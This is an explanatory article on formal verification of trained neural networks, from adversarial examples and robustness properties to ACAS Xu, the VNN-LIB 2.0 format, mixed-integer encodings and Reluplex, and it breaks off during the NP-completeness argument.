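# Formal guarantees for trained neural networks and their use in making networks more robust

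## Why test accuracy does not guarantee behaviour

Developers usually judge a trained neural network by its test accuracy, the share of examples held back from training that it gets right. Test accuracy is a fair guide to how the network will do on more data of the same kind, but it gives no certainty about any particular input outside the test set. That matters a good deal if the network helps to steer an aircraft or read a scan. Formal verification tries to prove how a trained network behaves on every input in a stated set.

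Makers of conventional safety-critical software faced a similar problem with testing. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) describes how aviation relied on massive test campaigns and expert reviews until a revision of its certification standard in the 2010s allowed the use of mathematical proof. Avionics engineers now use automatic tools to prove that programs of a few million lines contain no run-time errors. Comparable proofs are much harder to obtain for neural networks, partly because nobody wrote the rules that a network follows.

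### A trained network as a fixed function

A feed-forward network consists of layers of simple units, with no loops. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and applies an activation function to the result. The most common activation function is the ReLU, defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. Training adjusts the weights and constants. After training they are fixed, so the network is a mathematical function from inputs to outputs. A classifier outputs one score per class and picks the class with the highest score.

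A network with two inputs and two hidden units is enough to illustrate most of the methods in this field:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

m = 1 − h1 − h2

The hidden layer is the first layer of the running example that *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) uses in its overview of verification. The margin m is the score of the correct class minus the score of the only other class, so the classification is right whenever m is above 0. At the point (0, 0), m is 1. The property to prove is that m stays above 0 for every input in a box around that point, where x1 and x2 each lie between −e and e.

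This network is small enough to solve by hand. Each ReLU is either off or passes its input through, so h1 + h2 always equals the largest of four numbers: 0, x1 + x2, x1 − x2 and 2·x1. None of them can exceed 2e inside the box, and 2·x1 reaches 2e along the whole edge where x1 = e. The true worst case is therefore

smallest m = 1 − 2e,

and the property holds exactly when e is below 0.5. With e = 0.4 the margin never drops below 0.2. With e = 0.6 it falls to −0.2, for instance at the point (0.6, 0), where both hidden units output 0.6. Any method for bounding m from below can be marked against this number. A method that returns something lower than 1 − 2e is safe but loose, and one that returns something higher is wrong.

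### What the test set covers

Developers normally split their data into three parts. They use the training set to fit the weights, the validation set to guide choices such as the number of layers or when to stop training, and the test set to measure final accuracy. Naseer (2024), in *Establishing Formal Behavioral Guarantees for Trained Neural Networks*, points out that all three sets are finite samples of the possible inputs, so whole regions of the input space may appear in none of them.

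Even for simple problems, a test set covers only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 10,000 test images of 784 pixels each, with 256 grey levels per pixel. Shifting some of the pixels in a single image by one grey level, a change too small to see, can produce more than 10^236 different images. Testing checks only the original image. Researchers hope that the network treats the others the same way, which for a long time seemed too obvious to check.

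### Small changes to the input

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took correctly classified images and searched for the smallest change to each one that would make the network assign it to a chosen wrong class, while keeping every pixel within its legal range. Finding the true minimum is hard, so they approximated it with a standard optimisation routine. The routine found a change that caused the chosen error for every image they tried, in every network. The altered images are now called adversarial examples.

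"Intriguing properties of neural networks" describes an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 units and a test error of 1.64%. Adversarial changes averaging 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. Larger random noise, of size 0.1, caused no errors in the same network. Many of the adversarial examples also fooled other networks, including some trained on entirely separate data, so the weakness was not specific to one training run.

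A carefully chosen change can do much more damage than a larger random one. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains this with a weighted sum. Suppose a unit has n inputs whose weights have average size w. If every input moves by e, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the sum shifts by e·w·n. The total effect therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though no single input moves by more than e. Random changes mostly cancel, and with weights of equal size, their typical effect grows only with the square root of n. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, the chosen change moves the sum 28 times as far as a typical random change of the same size per pixel.

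ReLU networks are close enough to linear for the same argument to apply, and it leads to an attack that takes little compute. The attack calculates how the training loss changes with each pixel, then moves every pixel by e in whichever direction raises the loss. With e = 0.25, which leaves the digits readable, this one-step method made a network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, at an average confidence of 97.6%. The same kind of network had a test error of about 1%. Goodfellow and his co-authors compared such classifiers to a "Potemkin village" because they work well on natural data but not elsewhere.

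More than a decade of work on defences has reduced the problem without removing it. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 models trained specifically to resist attack. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the most robust model classifies 93.6% of unaltered test images correctly, but only 75.28% when an attacker may shift each colour value by up to 8/255. It is also less accurate on unaltered images than the best ordinary model, which reaches 99.5%. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes robustness to small bounded changes as a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved.

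### Rare classes

The other failure can occur without an attacker. Test accuracy is an average over the whole test set, so it can hide poor performance on a rare class. If one test image in a hundred belongs to some class, a network that misclassifies all of those images can still score 99%. The rare class is often the reason for building the system, as with a disease that few patients have.

A classifier usually does worse on some classes than others because a few classes supply most of its training examples. *Calibrating Biased Distribution in VFM-derived Latent Space via Cross-Domain Geometric Consistency* (2025) reports an example using *Places-LT*, a deliberately imbalanced collection of scene photographs. A classifier trained on this data, using features from the image model CLIP, reached 51.4% accuracy on the common classes and 21.3% on the rare ones. The paper's explanation is that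 training on imbalanced data gives the classes weights of very unequal size, which shrinks the region of input space that the classifier assigns to rare classes.

Reporting accuracy for each class helps only partly, because rare classes tend to have few test examples. A network that makes no mistakes on 20 test images of a class could, at 95% confidence, still have a true error rate of nearly 14% on that class. It may also take less noise to make the network misclassify images from a rare class than from a common one, even when its accuracy on the two is similar. Formal analysis can measure that difference.

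### Why a failed attack proves nothing

Attacks are good at exposing failures, but an attack that finds nothing is not reliable evidence of safety. In the small network, the property is false when e = 0.6, yet a gradient-based attack that starts at (−0.3, 0.1) never moves. Both hidden units are off there, so the margin stays at 1 for any small step and the gradient is zero. The margin is flat in this way over a quarter of the box.

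Trying points at random can miss violations too. With e = 0.51 the property is also false, but only about 1% of the box violates it, so a hundred random points have a 37% chance of missing that 1%. Serious attacks restart from many points, which would quickly find a violation here, but nobody knows how many restarts are enough for a network with thousands of inputs.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) show in *SoundnessBench* that strong attacks can miss failures known to exist. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify a total of 260 inputs, chosen in advance, while resisting attack everywhere nearby. They then attacked the networks using 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, plus a standard ensemble of other attacks. The attacks missed 206 of the 260 planted failures, even though some of the networks take only ten numbers as input. The failures are hard to find because the misclassified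 regions are tiny. In one network, the failures lay on average 0.00026 from the nearest correctly classified point, in a box extending 0.5 in each direction.

Tests have also missed weaknesses in published defences, even if ordinary training would rarely hide them as well as these artificial networks do. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a leading 2018 conference. Seven of them seemed strong only because their gradients gave attacks nothing useful to follow, much like the flat quarter of the small network, and the researchers broke all seven. Tramèr and colleagues later broke all thirteen of the defences they examined from 2018 to 2020. In the developers' own tests, the defences had looked strong mostly because the attacks were weak. For the same reason, the 75.28% in Bunzel's comparison is an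 upper bound, which a better attack could lower but not raise.

### What a proof would have to deliver

Certainty about a whole set of inputs requires a verifier rather than a test set. A verifier is a program that takes a network and a property and tries to prove the property or find a counterexample. A property is a requirement that every input in a given set produce an output meeting a given condition, such as m > 0 throughout the box. A counterexample is an input in the set for which the condition fails. The verifier answers "true" if it finds a proof, "false" if it finds a counterexample and "unknown" if it finds neither.

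Two qualities matter in a verifier:

- It is *sound* if it never reports a false property as proved.
- It is *complete* if, given enough time, it settles every property it accepts, so that "unknown" is never its final answer.

For the small network with e = 0.4, the true worst case is 0.2. If a sound verifier can only establish that m is at least −0.1, its bound is correct, but it must return "unknown" even though the property holds. Fast, incomplete methods typically behave this way. Complete verification of ReLU networks is possible in principle, but the problem is NP-complete, and the running time of known methods can grow exponentially with the number of units.

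Soundness separates a verifier from an attack. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, use a slightly weaker definition of completeness, under which a verifier need only answer "true" for every true property. By that definition, an attack that answers "true" whenever it finds no counterexample is complete. Its answer guarantees nothing, however, because it also answers "true" for a false property whenever the search fails.

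Counterexamples are also easier for an outsider to check than proofs. Anyone can run the network on a counterexample and look at the output, but if a verifier only returns "true", they have to trust the verifier and the people who programmed it. When Zhou and colleagues ran four well-known verifiers on their planted failures, three reported proofs of false properties because of bugs.

The guarantees so far have been qualitative, in that the property either holds on the whole set or does not. Naseer argues that this is often uninformative, because trained networks rarely satisfy a demanding property everywhere, so the answer will usually be no. In the small network, the answer is no for both e = 0.51 and e = 5, although about 1% of the box fails in the first case and about 65% in the second. A quantitative guarantee gives the probability of failure, either exactly or within stated limits,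 but it depends on an assumption about how likely each input is. The percentages above treat every point in the box as equally likely, which is seldom true of real inputs.

### From ten nodes to yearly competitions

The first attempts at such proofs, up to about 2012, dealt with networks of around ten nodes, according to Naseer. In *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, Pulina and Tacchella (2010) replaced the network with a simplified model and gave that to an existing logic solver. *Reluplex* (2017) made larger ReLU networks feasible by using a solver with built-in rules for the ReLU. It handled a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system an order of magnitude larger than existing techniques could analyse. The field has held a yearly competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020, and *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks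 Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023) reports that both the networks and the properties grew in size and complexity each year. Eight teams entered in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and eleven in July 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Its scoring gives soundness heavy weight, as a correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points and a wrong answer loses 150.

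### Analysis as part of development

A verifier that only rejects networks is of limited use to someone who needs a working one. From early on, researchers have wanted to use verification results to improve networks as well as judge them. Pulina and Tacchella, for example, used spurious counterexamples, failures that occur in their simplified model but not in the real network, to help automate the correction of the network's misbehaviour.

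Naseer describes the general scheme as a loop around the normal development cycle. Developers train a network, then write down the properties it should have and the noise it should withstand. Formal analysis finds where the properties fail and, if possible, how often. If the result is unacceptable, the developers change the network by altering the training data, training towards a different objective or editing the weights directly. They then have to run the analysis again, because changing the weights changes the function the network computes. A proof about the old network does not carry over to the new one, and a change that removes one counterexample can easily create another.

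## Stating what a network must do

A verifier can only work on a property that leaves nothing to interpretation. Nearly all properties have the same shape. Someone chooses a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, and the claim to prove is

for every x in X, f(x) is in Y,

where f is the trained network. X is known as the pre-condition and Y as the post-condition. For the small network, X is the box around (0, 0) and Y is the set of outputs with m > 0.

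In practice, verifiers receive a description of a counterexample ("x is in X and f(x) is not in Y") and look for an input that fits it. If no input fits, the description is unsatisfiable and the property holds. The yearly competition follows this convention, as Ladner and colleagues explain, so "unsat" in a results table means that the network has the property.

### Six kinds of property

Most published work checks either local robustness or output safety. Naseer argues that this is too narrow and defines several other properties. The six properties below all follow the general form or build on it.

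Local robustness means that no small change to one given input x alters its class:

for every x' with |x'i − xi| ≤ e in each input i, class(x') = class(x).

For the small network, local robustness at (0, 0) means that m stays above 0 everywhere in the box. Naseer also requires the network to classify x correctly, since otherwise a network that gives the same wrong answer for x and every input near it would count as robust.

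Noise tolerance turns the same idea into a number:

tolerance(x) = the largest e at which the network is locally robust at x.

The tolerance at (0, 0) is 0.5, or strictly any value below 0.5, because the two scores can tie at exactly 0.5. A verifier that only gives yes-or-no answers can still narrow down the tolerance if it is run with different values of e. *Reluplex* reports such a test on five arbitrary inputs to an aircraft network, and the results varied in a way that a single figure for the whole network would hide. Two of the inputs had a tolerance between 0.025 and 0.05, while the other three were still safe at 0.1, the largest value tried.

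Output safety does not start from an example at all. An engineer describes a region of inputs by what they mean physically, and forbids certain outputs there:

for every x in the region, f(x) is not in the forbidden set.

Monotonicity means that raising one input never moves the output the wrong way:

if x' equals x except that x'i ≥ xi, then f(x') ≤ f(x)

Depending on the application, a network may be required never to raise its output, or never to lower it, as a given input grows. In the small network, raising x1 never raises the margin m, because h1 + h2 is the largest of 0, x1 + x2, x1 − x2 and 2·x1, and none of those falls as x1 grows. No such rule holds for x2, since the margin rises from 0.7 at (0, −0.3) to 1 at (0, 0), then falls to 0.7 at (0, 0.3).

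Robustness bias compares classes. A network has it if, for some noise size e,

every correctly classified input of class A keeps its class under all noise up to e, and some noise up to e changes the class of an input from class B.

In the small network's input space, (0, 0) belongs to one class. At (0.6, 0), m is −0.2 and the network correctly picks the other class. The tolerances at these inputs are 0.5 and 0.1 respectively, so noise of size 0.2 can cause errors only in the second class. Read literally, Naseer's formula requires every allowed noise to change the network's answer on the weaker inputs. But the allowed noise includes zero, which changes nothing, so the definition only makes sense with "some" in place of "every".

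Input-node sensitivity concerns noise on one input at a time:

input i is insensitive at x if class(x) stays the same when xi alone changes by up to e.

Starting from (0, 0), raising x1 alone flips the class at 0.5, but lowering it never does. If only x2 changes, it must move by 1 in either direction to flip the class. A network can therefore be sensitive to positive noise on an input but not to negative noise.

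Noise tolerance, robustness bias and sensitivity can be determined by running many local robustness checks with different centres, sizes and directions, so they don't need a new kind of proof. Monotonicity is harder to express because it relates two inputs to each other.

### The ACAS Xu networks

The standard example of output safety is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises them when to turn. Its developers originally stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, a lot for certified avionics hardware. The neural networks trained to replace the table together take up less than 3 megabytes. Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters.

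There are 45 networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six hidden layers and takes five inputs:

- ρ, the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), in feet
- θ, the direction in which the intruder lies, in radians
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own, in radians
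- v_own and v_int, the two speeds, in feet per second

The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. Unlike most classifiers, the network selects the option with the lowest score.

*Reluplex* defines ten properties for these networks. The third, φ3, covers an intruder that is directly ahead and approaching, in which case the network must not advise "clear of conflict":

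if 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960, then the score for "clear of conflict" is not the lowest.

The Reluplex solver proved this for all 42 networks to which the property applies, in just under eight hours in total. The guarantee covers infinitely many encounters, but it is modest. At those speeds the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they would close a gap of 1,800 feet in less than a second. The property does not restrict which way the network advises turning, or what it advises at 1,900 feet.

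A counterexample can also reveal that the property is wrong. Under φ2, "clear of conflict" must never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. The solver found violations in 35 of the 36 networks the property was meant to cover. The developers decided that this behaviour was acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. A violation of φ8, by contrast, was a fault in the network. Its output disagreed with the lookup table it was supposed to reproduce, and the plan was to retrain it. The solver's results were correct in both cases, and telling the cases apart required an understanding of the system.

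### Which changes count as small

For local robustness, somebody has to decide what noise to allow. The usual choice is a limit on the size of the change δ after normalisation, which rescales all the inputs to a common range such as 0 to 1. There are three common measures of size:

L1: |δ1| + |δ2| + … + |δn|

L2: √(δ1² + δ2² + … + δn²)

L∞: the largest |δi|

The changes of L∞ size up to e form a box that contains every change of L1 or L2 size up to e, so a proof for the box also covers those changes. The small network's tolerance around (0, 0) is 0.5 under all three measures, because the most damaging change affects x1 alone.

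The choice of norm matters a great deal when a network has many inputs. If a unit sums 784 pixels with equal weights w, noise of L∞ size e can shift the sum by up to 784·w·e, noise of L2 size e by up to 28·w·e, and noise of L1 size e by up to w·e. A claim that a network is "robust to 0.1" is therefore meaningless without the norm.

Researchers usually allow a larger e for L2 to compensate, and then neither guarantee necessarily implies the other. For example, under an L2 limit of 2, an attacker can turn four black pixels of a digit fully white, which an L∞ limit of 0.1 forbids. But the attacker can't shift all 784 pixels by 0.1, which the L∞ limit allows, because that change has an L2 size of 2.8.

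Naseer objects to all three measures because real noise enters the raw measurement, before normalisation, and because inputs with different ranges don't suffer equally from the same normalised change. Her alternative is noise proportional to the raw value:

|δi| ≤ 0.01 · p · |xi|,

so that each reading can be off by up to p per cent. The ACAS Xu distance runs from 0 to 60,760 feet. If that range is normalised to a width of 1, a limit of 0.01 allows an error of 608 feet whether the intruder is 60,000 feet away or 1,500. Proportional noise of 1% allows 600 feet in the first case and 15 in the second.

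Whether that is more realistic depends on the sensor. It suits an instrument whose error grows with the reading, but many instruments also have a fixed minimum error, and proportional noise disappears at zero. At (0, 0) the allowed set for the small network shrinks to a single point, so the network trivially tolerates any percentage of noise. Black pixels, whose value is zero, never change either. When the intruder is dead ahead, θ is also zero, so the specification assumes a perfect sensor there, which is hard to justify.

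Proportional noise adds no work for the verifier, because the allowed set is still a box, only with sides of different lengths. Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, uses such a set, with inputs varying by 5%, for networks used in place of another model. These networks output numbers rather than classes, so the property is that each output stays between a lower and an upper limit.

All these sets treat the inputs as unrelated numbers, whereas many realistic changes alter thousands of pixels in a coordinated way. If a scene gets brighter by b, every pixel rises by b. Brightness changes up to 0.2 therefore form only a line through the L∞ box of size 0.2, so a network may be provably safe for all of them and still fail elsewhere in the box.

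Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, describe a more general version that uses a renderer R, a program that turns a description s of a scene into an image. The property becomes

for every scene s' close enough to s, f(R(s')) is in Y.

Here "close" refers to the scene, such as the position of a car, and not to pixel values. Moving the car by a metre can change the image more than any reasonable L∞ limit allows. A learned generative model can serve as the renderer R. The guarantee covers only the images that R can produce, so if R never draws rain on the lens, the proof does not apply to rain. Someone has to check separately that the rendered images resemble what the camera will record.

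### Properties that relate two runs

Monotonicity compares the network's outputs on two different inputs, so a single pair of sets X and Y for one run cannot express it. The same goes for global robustness, which covers all inputs at once instead of the surroundings of one. Asking that no small change anywhere alter the class would be hopeless, because any classifier that uses more than one class has a boundary somewhere, with inputs just on either side. *Reluplex* therefore limits how far the scores can move:

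if |xi − x'i| ≤ δ for every input i, then |f(x) − f(x')| ≤ ε for every output.

The small network satisfies this with ε = 2δ, since none of the four numbers that determine h1 + h2 can change by more than 2δ. To check it in general, the solver needs two copies of the network, which doubles the number of ReLUs. The inputs are also no longer confined to a small box. In 2017 the method worked only on small networks.

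For years the common file format could not directly describe a problem that compares two runs of a network. VNN-LIB, which the competition adopted in 2021, is a language for writing down properties, while the network itself sits in a separate file in ONNX format. Version 1.0 assumed one network with one input and one output, so people had to merge two copies of the network into a single ONNX file to compare two runs. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) object in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that the solver can then no longer reuse results from one copy for the other, and that the file it verifies isn't the file that anyone deploys.

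Version 1.0 had no exact grammar either, so solvers accepted incompatible variants of it, and it did not precisely define what a query meant mathematically. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues argue in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that such problems arose because the field had concentrated on algorithms and treated language support as secondary.

Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced the replacement in December 2025. A query can now declare several networks and state how they are related. Leaving out the line that gives the version, a search for a violation of "raising x1 never raises m" looks roughly like this:

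```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input A real [2])
  (declare-output M real [1]))
(declare-network g (equal-to f)
  (declare-input B real [2])
  (declare-output N real [1]))
(assert (<= A[0] B[0]))
(assert (== A[1] B[1]))
(assert (< M[0] N[0]))
```

The query is satisfiable if there are two inputs, A and B, with the same x2, where B has an x1 at least as large as A's and a larger margin. No such pair exists, so the right answer is "unsat". The phrase "equal-to f" specifies that both declarations refer to the same file. An alternative, "isomorphic-to", is for networks with the same structure but different weights. A developer can use it to check whether a retrained network still agrees with the old one over some region.

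Queries in version 2.0 can also constrain values inside the network, and they must declare the type of number involved. The type "real" lets the solver treat the network as exact arithmetic, although computers run it with rounding. Roy and colleagues checked the definition of the language in Agda, a proof assistant. According to Ladner and colleagues, every benchmark in the competition's regular track had a version in the new format by July 2026, though solvers fell back on the old format when they encountered something they could not handle.

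### Nobody can define a pedestrian

A better specification language helps only if someone knows what to write in it. Engineers could write the ACAS Xu properties because each input is a physical quantity with a unit and they know what counts as a collision. A camera image is a long list of pixel values, and nobody has a formula for which lists show a pedestrian. If such a formula existed, there would be little need to train a network. Similarly, nobody can write an exact definition of a harmful answer from a language model.

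Most proofs for image classifiers avoid the problem by relying on human labels. If someone has labelled a picture "pedestrian", the property to prove is that the network gives nearby pictures the same label. Such proofs cover very few images. Boxes of size 0.1 around all 10,000 MNIST test images would fill at most about 10^−544 of the space of possible images. Most of that space looks like static, so this fraction exaggerates the problem, but a new handwritten digit will almost certainly fall outside every box.

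The borrowed label can also be wrong for part of the box, since a large enough change turns one digit into another or into an unreadable smudge. Afzal (2026), in *From Counterexamples to Confidence*, examined counterexamples from leading verifiers and concluded that a significant number were false alarms caused by the robustness property rather than the network.

Afzal proposes several alternatives. Under "relaxed" robustness, a counterexample counts only if the network assigns high confidence to the wrong class. In one test on a photograph of a horse, an attacker could change each colour value by up to 16/255 and get a wrong answer, but never one with 80% confidence, so the network fails the standard property on that image but passes the relaxed one. Under "affinity" robustness, the user lists acceptable confusions, and only other misclassifications violate the property. For example, the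 list might allow a network to mistake a 7 for a 9 but not a 4 for a 9.

These properties are closer to what people want, but they require more human judgement. Somebody has to choose the 80% confidence threshold, and a network that made a dangerous mistake with 79% confidence would still satisfy the property.

### Partial properties in aviation

The usual reply to the specification problem is that a property is worth proving if any correct network would satisfy it, even if it does not define correct behaviour. A network that violates such a property must be faulty. Proofs that conventional avionics software is free of run-time errors work on the same principle, since they do not show that the program flies the aircraft well.

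In April 2023, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published a joint report, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA), on whether formal methods could help certify neural networks. Their test case was a network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment, for use by maintenance staff on the ground. They concluded that formal methods can supply evidence of stability (aviation's term for local robustness), robustness and intended behaviour for several of the agency's certification objectives, but that the tools needed further development, particularly for models with many inputs.

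Engineers can write useful properties for a network that predicts a bearing's remaining life without defining exactly what a worn bearing is. For example, a slight change in the sensor readings should not cause a large jump in the estimate, and a reading that indicates more damage should not lengthen the predicted life. *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (2023) turns requirements of this kind into formulas. Some of them apply to all inputs, and existing tools could not check those efficiently, so the work reduces them to a representative set. This makes the proofs feasible but brings back part of the uncertainty of testing, because someone has to argue that the set is representative.

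Satisfying a dozen partial properties does not prove that a network is safe, and EASA does not treat it as proof. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) acknowledges that a learned system's behaviour may be hard to describe fully through requirements. It therefore also expects evidence about the training data, human oversight and monitoring in service.

The rules are unfinished. EASA issued guidance in March 2024 for systems that assist people or work alongside them. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the European Union's AI Act, and planned a second proposal for 2026 covering the individual aviation domains, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). In June 2026 the agency opened a ten-week consultation on a third issue of its guidance, which adds reinforcement learning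 and more autonomous systems. The September paper still lists the November specifications and the third issue as proposals.

The guidance sets objectives but doesn't prescribe how to meet them. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that no regulatory guidelines yet cover the tools and methods a developer should use. A company that offers a formal proof as evidence must therefore justify its own choice of property, noise model and verifier.

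## Exact encodings for solvers and model checkers

To look for a counterexample, a verifier can turn the input set, the network and the opposite of the desired output condition into one list of constraints, then search for numbers that satisfy all of them. For the small network with e = 0.6, the list is:

−0.6 ≤ x1 ≤ 0.6 and −0.6 ≤ x2 ≤ 0.6

z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2

h1 = ReLU(z1) and h2 = ReLU(z2)

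m = 1 − h1 − h2

m ≤ 0

The encoding is exact, in that it neither leaves out any of the network's behaviour nor adds any.

Everything here is linear except the two ReLUs, and linear programming can solve large systems of linear constraints quickly. For each ReLU, either z ≤ 0 and h = 0, or z ≥ 0 and h = z. The simplest approach is to try every combination of these cases, which for two ReLUs means solving four linear problems. With e = 0.4, the smallest margin is 1 if both units are off and 0.2 in each of the other three combinations, so there is no counterexample and the property is proved. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, which would require about 2 × 10^90 linear problems. Practical methods therefore have to avoid nearly all of them.

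### A switch for every ReLU

Mixed-integer programming extends linear programming with variables that must be whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, give each ReLU a switch s, which is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. If z is known to lie between a lower limit l and an upper limit u, with l below zero and u above it, four constraints describe h = ReLU(z) exactly:

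h ≥ 0

h ≥ z

h ≤ u·s

h ≤ z − l·(1 − s)

With s = 1, the last constraint becomes h ≤ z, which together with h ≥ z forces h = z. With s = 0, the third constraint forces h = 0, and the last reduces to the known bound z ≥ l.

In the small network with e = 0.6, both z1 and z2 lie between −1.2 and 1.2, so the last two constraints for the first unit are h1 ≤ 1.2·s1 and h1 ≤ z1 + 1.2·(1 − s1). A solver can return x1 = 0.6 and x2 = 0 with both switches on. Then z1, z2, h1 and h2 are all 0.6, and the margin m is −0.2. If the solver minimises m instead of stopping at the first solution, it also proves that no point in the box has a lower margin.

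The limits l and u strongly affect the running time. A solver typically starts by letting each switch take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem linear, and tries 0 and 1 separately only if the result is inconclusive. With e = 0.4, the true worst case is 0.2. The encoding is exact whether the limits are −0.8 and 0.8 or −10 and 10, but the first step gives a bound of −0.2 with the tighter limits and −9.4 with the looser ones.

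Even the best limits leave some slack in the encoding. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2018) shows that this encoding is as tight as possible for a ReLU with one input, but not for one that receives a weighted sum of several. At the corner (0.6, −0.6) of the small network's box, z1 is 0, so h1 should be 0, but the constraints allow h1 to be as high as 0.6 when the switch is at 0.5.

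A unit whose z never changes sign within the input set needs no switch. For example, in a box of size 0.2 around (0.5, 0), z1 and z2 both stay between 0.1 and 0.9, so the small network is linear there. Tjeng and colleagues first look for such units with quick, rough limits, then run slower calculations only where the sign is still unclear. They tested this with noise of L∞ size 0.1 on an MNIST network trained to resist attack, and it took an average of 3.5 seconds per image. When they computed the limits over all possible images instead of the box around each one, the average time rose to 58 seconds and the average number of cases explored rose from about 2 to 650.

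Their verifier handled networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs. It was also the first to determine the exact robustness of an MNIST classifier at this noise size, finding a counterexample for 4.38% of the test images and proving the rest robust.

### Reluplex

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers combine Boolean logic with arithmetic, so a ReLU can be encoded directly as an if-then-else statement. In 2017, this was too slow for ACAS Xu. *Reluplex* reports a test on eight simple problems, all of which had solutions, with a limit of four hours each. Two well-known SMT solvers solved none, two others solved two each, and Gurobi, a commercial mixed-integer solver, solved three.

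The Reluplex algorithm solved all eight, each in at most 93 seconds. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming. Simplex keeps a trial value for every variable and repeatedly corrects values outside their limits, adjusting other variables so that the equations still hold. Reluplex also allows h to differ temporarily from max(0, z) and corrects these differences one at a time.

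On the small network with e = 0.6, one possible run goes like this:

1. Start with x1 = x2 = 0 and both units at 0. The margin is 1, but the query requires m ≤ 0.
2. Raise h1 to 1, which brings m down to 0. Now h1 disagrees with z1, which is still 0.
3. Raise z1 to 1 by setting x1 to 1. That is outside the box, so reduce x1 to 0.6 and raise x2 to 0.4.
4. Now z2 is 0.2 but h2 is 0. Raise h2 to 0.2, which lowers m to −0.2.

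All the constraints now hold, so (0.6, 0.4) is a counterexample. This run did not need to split any ReLU into separate on and off cases. Reluplex splits a ReLU only after repairing it five times, and then uses the new bounds to work out whether other ReLUs are on or off. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest.

The running times varied enormously between properties:

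| Property | Networks | Result | Total time | Case splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ1: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold if the intruder is distant and slow | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours for the 41 | 1,522,384 |
| φ4: no "clear of conflict" if a slower intruder is directly ahead and moving away | 42 | all proved | 3.5 hours | 23,940 |
| φ6: "clear of conflict" if the intruder is far enough away | 1 | proved | 50 hours | 548,496 |
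| φ7: no strong turn if vertical separation is large | 1 | timed out | – | – |
| φ8: "clear of conflict" or "weak left" if vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left" | 1 | counterexample | 11 hours | 116,697 |

Much of the difference comes from the size of the input set. φ4 covers a narrow range of distances and angles, while φ7 covers every distance, angle and speed the network accepts. The same effect appears in the local robustness tests, where the proof for one input took 6 seconds with noise of 0.01 and about four hours with noise of 0.1.

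Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic because exact fractions would be at least ten times slower. It measures the accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and corrects it if necessary, but this does not guarantee soundness.

Reluplex lost its lead over mixed-integer programming later that year, when Tjeng and colleagues found their own mixed-integer encoding 100 to 1,000 times faster at finding the smallest change that fools a network. The tasks were different, but Gurobi probably did poorly in the earlier test partly because it was given a very large constant in place of the tighter limits l and u.

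Other methods overtook Reluplex on ACAS Xu as well. For one of the networks, *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (2020) reports 6,156 seconds for Reluplex, 3,637 for its successor Marabou, 177 for ReluVal (which uses bounds and case splits), and 111 for the paper's own method. Researchers still build on Reluplex, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends it to convolutional networks, which are commonly used for images.

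### Why no method is fast on every network

The proof that verification is NP-complete encodes a logic problem called 3-SAT in a network. A 3-SAT formula is made of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to assign true or false to each variable so that every clause is true. No known algorithm solves all such problems quickly, and most experts believe none exists.

If true is 1 and false is 0, one ReLU can evaluate a clause with the three terms q1, q2 and q3:

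y = 1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3)

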